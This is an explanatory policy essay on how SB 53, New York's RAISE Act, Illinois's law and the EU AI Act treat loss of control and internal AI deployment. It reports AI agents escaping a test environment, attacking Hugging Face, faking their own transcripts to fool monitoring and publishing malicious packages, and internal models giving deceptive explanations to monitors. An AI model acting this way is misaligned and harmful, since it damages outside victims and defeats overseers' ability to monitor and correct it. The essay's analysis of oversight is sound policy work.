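All three state laws deal with loss of control, the danger that critics most often associate with automated research. But California's SB 53, the only one of the three in effect in July 2026, probably did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

SB 53 mentions loss of control in several clauses, and New York and Illinois copied most of the wording. Some of these clauses require a developer to act, some only require it to describe what it does, and some create no duty.

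### Loss of control in SB 53, clause by clause

In the opening findings of the official text, the California Legislature names loss of control, hacking and biological attacks as catastrophic risks that advanced AI could pose. Findings explain why a legislature acted but impose no duties. The matching finding in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the final RAISE Act, mentions catastrophic risks but gives no examples.

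The definition of catastrophic risk instead lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the kinds of dangerous conduct, but the act doesn't define evasion. A model that copies itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a model evades control if it ignores an instruction while its developer can still switch it off, as OpenAI's model did when it posted results on GitHub.

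Evasion counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that meets the act's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. This fits a sudden escape better than the slow sabotage of research that Transformer warns about. The definition would cover slow sabotage only if the sabotage made a single later disaster foreseeable. The definition sets the scope of duties elsewhere in the act but creates none itself.

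Those duties begin with the frontier AI framework, which must cover ten topics. One is how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This clause comes closest to addressing the critics' main worry, since it plainly covers a model that disables its monitoring while doing research. Another topic is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

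For each topic, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. The act does not directly require any particular test, safeguard or review. But the developer must follow its own framework, so a test becomes compulsory only if the developer promises in the framework to run it.

Besides asking for more detail, New York requires a developer to describe how it "handles" the same topics. "Handles" arguably implies that the company already does something about each one, while California's "approach" could be little more than a principle. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315 uses California's wording.

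| Part of SB 53 | What it covers | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk | Nothing |
| Definition of catastrophic risk | A model evading control, where this could cause very large harm | Nothing by itself |
| Framework: internal use | Catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | A description, which the developer must then follow |
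| Framework: review | The decision to release a model or use it extensively internally | A description, which the developer must then follow |
| Internal-use summaries | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | An action: sending a summary to the state |
| Incident reports | Critical safety incidents, including some losses of control | An action: reporting within 15 days |
| Statements about risk | Catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Not making materially false or misleading statements |

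### A description without a minimum standard

Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that all three state laws require developers to publish more about their safety practices, but "there's nothing requiring those safety practices to meet any minimum bar for quality". The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 don't fully answer this objection, because the auditor checks whether a company follows its plan, not whether the plan is good.

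Suppose one company writes that it will "review risks from internal use as appropriate", while another promises that no more than 50 employees will use a new model until an independent team has tried and failed to make it evade monitoring. Both have described an approach, though New York might reject the first description as too vague. The second company is probably safer, but it has made a specific promise that the Attorney General can enforce, so a lawyer advising either company would have good reason to prefer the vague wording.

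Legislators knew that the bill set no standard. In July 2025, committee staff at the California State Assembly wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a company could admit to doing nothing. The final act is slightly stricter, because developers must explain how they manage these risks, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework would probably have to cover internal use to comply, but poor coverage would probably be enough.

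The word "extensively" adds to the uncertainty. Kwon and Casper point out that the California and New York acts give no guidance on whether it refers to the duration or volume of use, how closely the company has connected the model to its other systems, or how much the company relies on the results. These measures can conflict. A model that 3,000 employees use to summarise emails has little influence on the company's research, while one that 20 researchers let run experiments day and night on thousands of chips may largely determine what the next model looks like. A company that counted users could treat only the first case as extensive use, although critics worry about the second.

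But the missing definition of "extensively" matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest when they call extensive use the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations, because it affects only the review that the framework must describe. The framework must separately address managing risk from any internal use, so it must deal with the 20 researchers' work however the company defines the word. Still, a company that reads it narrowly can start using a model on a small scale without the review, which is a real gap if a small team can do dangerous work.

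A company could close this gap by writing a definition into its framework, such as any use in which the model can change training code. New York's new office could also close it by regulation. But under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting standards as equivalent to the state's.

The act sets no penalty for losing control of a model. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. A developer that followed a weak framework, reported what it had to and still lost control would owe nothing. Late in the legislative process, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. For a company that only just counts as a large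 developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue, and for the largest companies the share is far smaller.

### Which incidents a developer must report

Incident reporting is a stronger duty because it applies regardless of what the developer's framework contains. But the developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", which the three states define almost identically.

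The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under two further conditions

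Theft or loss of control therefore does not trigger the reporting duty by itself. If a foreign state copied the weights of the best model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless someone died or was physically injured as a result. Such harm could take months or years to occur and might be impossible to trace to the theft. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* attributes the injury condition to late amendments.

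The act has a second, slightly wider definition in the chapter that protects employees who report dangers. There, a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property, according to the copy in AGORA. But this definition doesn't extend what the company has to report to the state.

In California, the developer has 15 days to report the incident after "discovering" it. A company in the middle of an investigation might argue that it hasn't yet discovered anything. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but the period can begin once the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

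If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, before either deadline. But none of the laws sets a deadline for noticing an incident, and the attack had ended a week before OpenAI identified its own agents. A company with poor monitoring could learn of an attack much later and still report it on time.

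The report can be brief, but it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting form must also cover whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert the state directly. The authorities must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public.

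### The Hugging Face breach under the state laws

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, examined the European rules on such incidents in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and SB 53's rules in a companion piece. LawAI points out that SB 53's four kinds of event matter only if the model involved is a frontier model, which means it took more than 10^26 operations to train. Public information does not show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the breach meets that threshold. If it does not, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report that model's conduct, however serious. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so its training compute could matter as well.

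If the models did cross the threshold, most of the definition still doesn't fit.

| Kind of event | Condition on harm | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Nothing known on that scale |
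| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | The conduct fits, but there was no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | None, but the conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

SB 53 defines property as tangible or intangible, so the harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises could include stolen or corrupted data. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. The agents' conduct also matches two items in the definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the evasion of control. But nobody has reported damage close to the definition's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

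That leaves deception. According to LawAI, some of the agents successfully faked their own transcripts, the records of what they had done. This looks like a deceptive technique that subverts monitoring. Breaking out of the test environment might not be enough on its own, since a model can do that without deceiving anyone.

The deception must also take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers sometimes give a model a staged opportunity to switch off its monitor, to see whether it will do so and lie about it. The exception avoids giving developers a reason to run fewer of these tests, which they would have if they had to report every model that failed one.

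The exception probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI could reply that agents in a hacking test are invited to get around barriers, and that faking a transcript is one way to do so. This reply seems weak because the isolation and the records were there to keep the test safe, not to serve as targets. A developer would have a much better argument if a model broke out during a test of deception and attacked an outsider, because the exception depends on what the test was designed to do, and the act doesn't limit it to tests that stay under control.

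The remaining condition, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to apply. The act doesn't specify a baseline for the increase, which could be the developer's earlier estimate or the risk from other models. METR's interpretation, that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, could support a claim that the breach revealed little new danger. But an unprompted attack by hundreds of agents would almost certainly raise any sensible estimate of catastrophic risk. LawAI argues that developers cannot make this judgement with confidence.

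The commentator Mackenzie Arnold concluded that the breach "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify as a reportable incident" under any of the three state laws, according to Transformer. He is clearly right about theft, catastrophe and loss of control. But the breach could plausibly qualify as deception because of the fake transcripts, and his "seemingly" allows for that. LawAI likewise writes only that such attacks will "often" not be covered. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies. If it decides not to report, the Attorney General would have to learn of the incident some other way and then show that the incident demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

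New York might reach a different result after its act takes effect in January. The New York State Senate's text lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. That wording seems broad enough to allow a rule that developers report escapes that injure nobody, although a developer could argue that the office has no authority to expand a list the legislature wrote.

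The other incidents of 2026 are no easier to classify. The model that posted its results on GitHub disobeyed OpenAI in public, so its behavior is hard to call deception. The internal models that reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors fit that description much better, if the unnamed sources are right. Even then, the company would first have to decide that the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

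Federal law does not fill the gap. In September 2026, CNA explained that developers have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. These rules could cover some breaches by AI agents, but they apply only when a breach affects investors or personal data, and a model could escape without affecting either.

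LawAI sees a "colorable argument" (a plausible one) that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to the attack itself. Courts would have to decide whether a company can have the necessary intent when its agents attack someone without instructions. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the argument and Congress to cover developers that recklessly cause unauthorised access. But prosecution would not replace a duty to report the attack, since prosecutors have to know that it happened.

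### The same breach under EU law

OpenAI did report the breach to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI. The legal basis for that report is uncertain, and the American states don't have a clear rule either.

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The legislators wrote its definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it after adding rules for models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike California's definition, it covers other serious harms even when nobody is killed or injured, and it sets no $1 billion threshold for property damage.

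Only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face breach. LawAI notes that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. The agents damaged none, so the definition would exclude the breach if read literally. California's law includes intangible property, but its damage threshold is too high for the breach to qualify.

The Commission has tried to fix the mismatch with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which someone steals a model's weights or the model itself copies them out. LawAI infers from "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to a serious cybersecurity breach. On that reading the Hugging Face attack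 would count, and LawAI thinks the number of agents, their escape from isolation and the fake transcripts help show that it was serious.

Neither document binds the courts, but the Commission alone enforces these rules, so its interpretation matters a good deal in practice. LawAI also argues that this interpretation fits the purpose of incident reporting, which is to tell regulators about risks that only the companies can see. This is a good argument about what the rule should mean, but a company that wanted to keep an incident quiet could still point to the definition the legislators wrote.

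The other difficulty is whether the Act applied to the models at all. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol is the more natural basis for a duty to report. Once Sol brought the incident under the Act, the report had to cover the internal model too, because a report that omitted the main attacker would lack the relevant information.

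So the duty may have depended on two days. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the internal model, it could have argued that the Act didn't apply and that it owed the AI Office nothing. Kwon and Casper are more confident, writing that the Code ensures regulators learn of serious cybersecurity breaches "even if a model is never released". This is true of a model that the Act already covers, but the Act may not cover a model used only inside the company.

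OpenAI's conduct in other cases suggests that companies do not treat the duty as broad. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, according to LawAI, and it has not revealed whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. The Hugging Face report therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to report an attack already attracting a lot of attention, but not that the EU's rule would have made it do so.

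### The case for gathering evidence first

Defenders of SB 53 accept that it sets no minimum safety standard but argue that this was sensible. In a report for Carnegie, Singer and colleagues, some of whom have since joined Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services, call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose what they do, and uses the results to inform later laws.

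The case of OpenAI's long-running model supports this approach. If a legislature had required specific tests by law in 2025, it could easily have chosen tests like the ones that missed that model's failures, and companies might then have treated passing them as sufficient. Published frameworks let outsiders compare several companies' methods before anyone makes one compulsory.

The other part of the defence is that SB 53 makes a framework enforceable. Before the act, a company could break its own safety policy and face little more than criticism. Now a large developer that promises to review a model before extensive internal use, and doesn't, can face a civil penalty. This is a real change, but it matters most when the promise is specific, and the act gives companies a reason to avoid specific promises. New York's requirement to describe methods in detail should reduce that problem if the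 state enforces it.

The defence is much weaker for incident reporting. A law meant to produce evidence should at least require reports of the clearest warnings, and an autonomous attack on another company is one of the clearest so far. Reporting such an attack wouldn't force a company to adopt an unproven safeguard, so the worry about acting too early hardly applies. A low threshold could overwhelm a small office with reports of minor misbehaviour, but the law could exclude trivial events without waiting until someone is hurt. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

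LawAI reports that California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs the Government Operations Agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. The order requires only a recommendation, so the injury condition will remain until the legislature changes it.

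## What regulators are told and what they can check

Once a company releases a model, customers report faults, researchers test it for dangerous abilities, journalists cover it and competitors compare it with their own products. Regulators can learn a good deal from this evidence without asking the developer. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment produces no such evidence, so regulators know only what the company discloses.

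"None" is a little too strong after the incidents of 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and anyone could have found the benchmark results that another OpenAI model posted on GitHub. But outsiders could notice these events only because the models had reached systems outside the company. A model that biased experiments on its developer's cluster would leave outsiders nothing to find. And someone who sees an attack or a stray posting can't easily tell which model was behind it or what else that model can do.

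### The circularity argument

Kwon and Casper think that this lack of information undermines enforcement from the start. They describe normal oversight as a sequence:

1. The regulator establishes that the law covers an activity.
2. It demands information about the activity.
3. It judges from that information whether the company complies.
4. It enforces the law if the company doesn't.

A regulator may be unable to show that a law applies to an internal model. That may depend on how much computing power the company used to train the model, what the model can do and whether staff already rely on it. Only the company knows these facts, and the regulator has no authority to demand them until it has shown that the law applies. Kwon and Casper write that under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach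 of its duty to cooperate. The government would find out only if an employee reported the system or the company released it.

This argument is strongest for an unknown company. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and most of them sell models. Officials can suspect that California's SB 53 covers OpenAI without seeing a confidential document, but the state doesn't know which models OpenAI is running this month, who uses them and with what permissions.

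A legislature could close that gap by requiring every covered developer to list its internal models, or by authorising an office to ask for such a list, so the gap is not really circular. SB 53 does neither and relies instead on a periodic summary that the company writes.

### One summary, from company to state

Take again the developer that finishes training a model in March, starts using it internally in April and sells it from September. Suppose the developer sends California a summary at the end of each quarter. The state could first read about the internal use at the end of June, almost three months after it began.

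The company files its summary through a confidential portal that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) also uses for incident reports. SB 53 requires "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Cal OES's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, repeats this wording but doesn't list what a summary should contain. The company doesn't have to name the model, say when staff began using it, describe the tests or report the scores. It could arguably comply by stating that it assessed its internal models this quarter and considers the risk low.

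The deadline is flexible too. In the text the California Legislature passed, a developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" that it communicates in writing. The act doesn't require the office to approve the new schedule. A company that chose six months would have to defend that as reasonable only if someone challenged it. On that schedule, the first summary to cover the model in the example might arrive after the model was on sale.

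SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. An internal-use summary that left out a serious failure could be misleading, but the state would first have to learn of the failure, and the company may have discarded the evidence by then. The act requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it has no similar rule for the test results behind an internal-use summary.

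### The reader in Sacramento

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send. It does not require the office to review internal-use summaries, which only staff with "a specific need to know" may see. Transformer reported in July 2026 that a single AI Science Advisor is assigned to review them.

The California Council on Science and Technology announced two AI Science Advisors, who started in June (CCST 2026). Michael Chen went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries. Justin Norman went to the Department of Technology, where he advises on the law's definitions and thresholds. Chen said he looked forward to reviewing companies' assessments of internal use. He works closely with a cyber policy team and reports to the head of the state's cybersecurity centre, so others with a need to know may also read the summaries.

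Chen is well qualified. At METR he advised developers on how to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, and worked on an outside review of one developer's report on sabotage by AI agents. He has some independence from the office because CCST employs him and places him there. But he also has to advise on safety incidents and cyber defence and coordinate with other agencies. He arrived five months after SB 53 took effect, so companies on a quarterly schedule would have had to file at least once before he started.

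If ten companies each file four summaries a year, the official has 40 to read, which one person can easily do. But the act gives him no means of checking whether they are true. He can't demand the underlying test results, inspect a company's computers or try out the model. He can ask for these things, and a company that wants good relations with the state may agree.

In a Carnegie report co-written with Chen, Singer and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53 "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The act's text gives little support for this when it comes to internal use. Their claim that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate models is better supported.

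If Chen reads a summary that worries him, the most he can do is send a strongly worded email to the Attorney General, according to Transformer, which describes oversight as "strictly voluntary". It's unclear whether SB 53 allows even that email. The act lets the state pass on incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Kwon and Casper read it as covering reports in general. The Attorney General's staff could also argue that they need to know the contents to enforce the act.

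But "strictly voluntary" is an overstatement, because the Attorney General could sue if a summary showed that a company had broken its own framework. California's Government Code also gives the Attorney General a general power to subpoena records in an investigation. However, SB 53 doesn't allow any official to order the company to stop using the model.

The summaries also add little to the public evidence that SB 53 is meant to produce. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised report on critical safety incidents. The act requires no such report on internal-use summaries, so legislators may never learn whether companies' assessments are becoming more worrying. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed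 rules can. That is a reasonable defence of the public frameworks, which outsiders can compare and criticise, but a weaker one of summaries that perhaps only a few officials will read.

### What an informative report would contain

The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues proposes a single standard for internal-use reports that would suit California, New York and the EU. Its summary says all three frameworks require developers to report their safeguards and any remaining risks. That is a broader duty than the one in the text of California's SB 53, which requires only a summary of assessments.

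In each report, the developer should argue that the new internal model is safe to deploy. The guide says harm occurs when three risk factors are present together with at least one of two threat vectors, or routes to harm, one of which is an insider at the company. It lists indicators to report for each pairing of a threat vector with a risk factor, and suggests sending the insider-threat indicators to regulators in confidence. It says developers can usually limit the report to their most capable or most dangerous internal model.

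| | Maheshwari and colleagues' guide | SB 53's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| When a report is due | When staff get a substantially more capable or riskier model | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Main content | An argument that the model is safe to deploy | A summary of any risk assessment |
| Evidence | Indicators for each threat and risk factor | Not specified |
| Insider threats | Indicators, sent to regulators in confidence | Not mentioned |

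In April, a report written to this standard might state that 300 engineers can use the model in the example, that the model can start training runs but not alter the monitoring software, and that a second model checks all of its actions. It might also give the share of planted sabotage attempts that the monitor caught. These details are invented, but they show why an argument is more useful than a conclusion. If the monitor caught 70% of the attempts, Chen could ask why the company considers that enough, whereas he would have nothing specific to question if the company wrote only that it considers the risk low.

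Companies can write such reports. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, which examined whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own goals in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed it and broadly agreed. Outsiders could dispute each step of the argument, which they can't do with a confidential summary. But the report came out five months after Anthropic released the model in May, and staff had started using the model before its release.

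A longer report would not be easier to trust. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, claims that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important facts, such as cases of models going rogue. It is hard to establish that this happens consistently, because many of the reports are confidential. Still, a company has an interest in presenting its model as safe, and Kwon and Casper point out that regulators who receive summaries instead of data have to accept the company's account without checking it.

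### Registration in New York

New York's registration requirement addresses the first step of the circularity argument by requiring large developers to identify themselves to the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reports that the disclosure statement contains the company's identity and contact details, plus its owners if it is privately or closely held. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), companies must renew the statement at least every two years and whenever their ownership changes.

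The state will therefore have a list of large developers but not of their models. A company could register in December, start using a far more capable model in January and not have to change its statement. Kwon and Casper make the same objection. The office would have to learn of the new model from the company's internal-use summary, and the act requires no more in that summary than California's does.

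New York has a better chance of checking what companies write. Large developers will share the cost of administering the disclosure duties, which gives the state a source of money for staff. The new office, DIGIT, can issue regulations, and Transformer notes that these could in theory specify what the summaries must contain. DIGIT's guidance already sets quarterly deadlines, according to The National Law Review. Kwon and Casper also find that the act lets DIGIT pass reports to the Attorney General, a power that is in doubt in California.

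In November 2026 the state also opened a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. Infobae reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. That could give the office the kind of technical expertise that Chen has to supply largely on his own in California. But the frameworks are public documents about general methods, and to evaluate an internal model the centre would need access that a company could refuse.

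### A framework now, a model report later

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the Commission's AI Office two documents, a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report. Kwon and Casper, quoting the Code, call the Framework a "high-level description" of how a company manages risk. The Model Report describes a particular model's capabilities and includes its evaluation results, but it is due only when the company places that model on the market.

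In the example, the AI Office could read in April how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to use, but would normally have to wait until September to read how this model did. Kwon and Casper conclude that when a model stays inside a company, European regulators may see only the company's policy and any serious incident.

California's summary doesn't depend on a release, so it can arrive while the model is still used only internally. The EU's Model Report is far more detailed but can come too late. A regulator that received a Model Report every three months would know much more than either regulator does now.

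Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can request access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses. No official in California has comparable powers under SB 53.

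The Commission may be unable to use these powers on an internal model, because it has to know that the model exists and the Act has to apply to it. The duty to notify the Commission about models above the compute threshold helps it learn of them, at least when a company means to sell them in the EU. A company that planned to keep its model private could contest the request by arguing that the Act does not apply. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used any of these powers on an unreleased model.

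### Audits of a company's own plan

An outside auditor could check what a company tells the state, but the Illinois audits will test only whether the company follows its own safety plan.

This is still useful. Suppose a company's plan promises to run 12 tests before extensive internal use of a model and to let no more than 300 employees use it. An auditor with access to the records could find that the company ran only 10 of the tests, or that 900 employees had accounts. Neither Chen nor DIGIT could learn that from a summary. Since breaking the plan is illegal, the audit would also give the Attorney General evidence to act on.

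The auditor could not tell from compliance alone whether the 12 tests were any good. An auditor could have correctly confirmed that OpenAI ran every planned test on its long-running model, but this would not have made the model any less likely to misbehave. If a plan promises only to manage risks "as appropriate", there may be almost nothing to audit.

California has passed two laws on auditing, but Moses points out that neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates state-approved verifiers that companies may choose to hire, and a court can consider such an audit if someone later sues the company over harm from AI. The criteria for approving verifiers are due by May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence.

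Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 told state agencies to speed up both laws. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Length News, 2026) reports that the order also asked experts how California might require independent organisations to check companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The resulting recommendations, announced on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), go further and would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing through training, development and deployment.

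| Check | What the company is measured against | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Its own safety plan | Compulsory from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Safety and risk, as assessed by a state-approved verifier | Voluntary |
| Proposal in the September order | Standards that an independent verifier considers adequate | Under consideration |
| November recommendations | Baseline standards set by the state | Not law |

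If the state sets the standard, a company can't make it easier to meet by rewriting its own plan. But the state would have to know what makes a good test, and it could easily choose one that models soon learn to pass. An independent verifier could update its standards faster, though companies that chose and paid their verifiers would have a reason to prefer lenient ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

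Another weakness of an annual audit is that the system keeps changing after it has been checked. The September order also asked for proposals to station independent verifiers inside the companies.

Embedded evaluators could see a change in a model's permissions the week it happened. To recognize when a change mattered, they would need at least a current list of the models that staff use, including versions without safeguards. They would have to test each model with the tools and permissions it has in internal use, because a model that seems harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it can start training runs. They would also need the raw records of what the models did, stored where the models can't alter them. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked their own transcripts, which would have misled an evaluator who relied on them.

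METR's investigation of that attack shows that outsiders can do this kind of work. METR reconstructed how the agents had communicated and their probable reasons for attacking, and published its findings about five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents. But METR was investigating a known event whose damage was already public. An embedded evaluator would have to look for problems nobody had noticed, among far more records, while the company kept changing the system.

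Evaluators who depend on a company for office space, data and perhaps fees may also hesitate to report bad news. A legislature could reduce this problem by having the state choose and pay them, and by letting them report to the state without the company's permission. An evaluator who discovered that a model was tampering with its successor's training could then tell the state rather than only the company, but under SB 53 as it stands, the state couldn't order the company to stop using the model.

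## Reliance on whistleblowers

No state law yet requires a developer to admit independent evaluators, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. For now, a company's own staff are the people most likely to notice that it has broken its duties on internal use. For example, if a company's framework promises a review before staff use a new model extensively, managers might skip it. Customers would not have seen the model, and the company's next summary to the state may not mention the skipped review. An employee who expected the review could tell the Attorney General that it never took place.

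In its analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that experts who warn of danger need stronger protection because AI models are opaque and few rules govern their development. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats the act's protections as a way to enforce its other duties.

### Who may tell whom in California

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer can't use a contract to stop these employees from disclosing information about a violation of SB 53 or a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", or retaliate against them for disclosing it. The protection still applies if an employee is mistaken but had reasonable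 cause to believe there was such a violation or danger.

The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or the public, even in an emergency. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports. Older California law, however, lets an employee report a violation to that office.

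Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A middle manager therefore can't lawfully keep a warning from the board. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the act doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the employee, and in a small safety team that may be easy.

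If a company dismisses a covered employee who reported a danger, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can block the dismissal while the case continues and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. These rules matter more than the fine of up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of the annual revenue of a company that only just counts as large.

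### A safety researcher and an engineer

In the earlier example, a developer starts using a model internally in April. In May, a safety researcher finds that the model can often evade monitoring, and managers extend its use anyway. She is a covered employee on any reading of the definition. If the company promised in its framework to keep the model within a small team until it passed her test, the company has broken SB 53, and she can report that.

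If the company's framework made no relevant promise, an employee who reports a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it meets the act's threshold for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will stay silent because they can't estimate the harm from such new risks. A report may also achieve little, since the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

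In the same month, an infrastructure engineer investigating a chip shortage finds experiments that nobody ordered and records that don't match what the model ran. He has never worked on catastrophic risk, so it is unclear whether he is a covered employee. For employees' reports, critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes a loss of property. The Institute therefore thinks "covered employee" could include anyone with some responsibility for information security. On a narrow reading, it includes only the safety team, or even just part of it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

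Even if the engineer isn't covered, California's general whistleblower law protects him when he reports what he reasonably believes to be a violation of law. The false records could be deception that the company must report to the state within 15 days. To rely on this rule, he would have to know it, judge whether the deception met the act's condition of increased catastrophic risk, and have grounds to think the company hadn't already filed a confidential report.

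| | Safety researcher | Infrastructure engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General | Protected | Protected | Generally not protected |
| Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Protected only if he counts as covered | Generally not protected |
| Uses the anonymous internal channel | Yes, at a large developer | Unclear | No right to use it |
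| Tells the press | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected |

Whistleblower protection for contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack models and look for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to count them as an employee, but an outside evaluation firm has no protection under SB 53.

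### New York, Illinois and Europe

Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower provisions in New York's RAISE Act comparable to California's. They published this in January 2026, before the governor signed the final version. The finding probably still holds, because the registration rule they describe matches the one in the final act.

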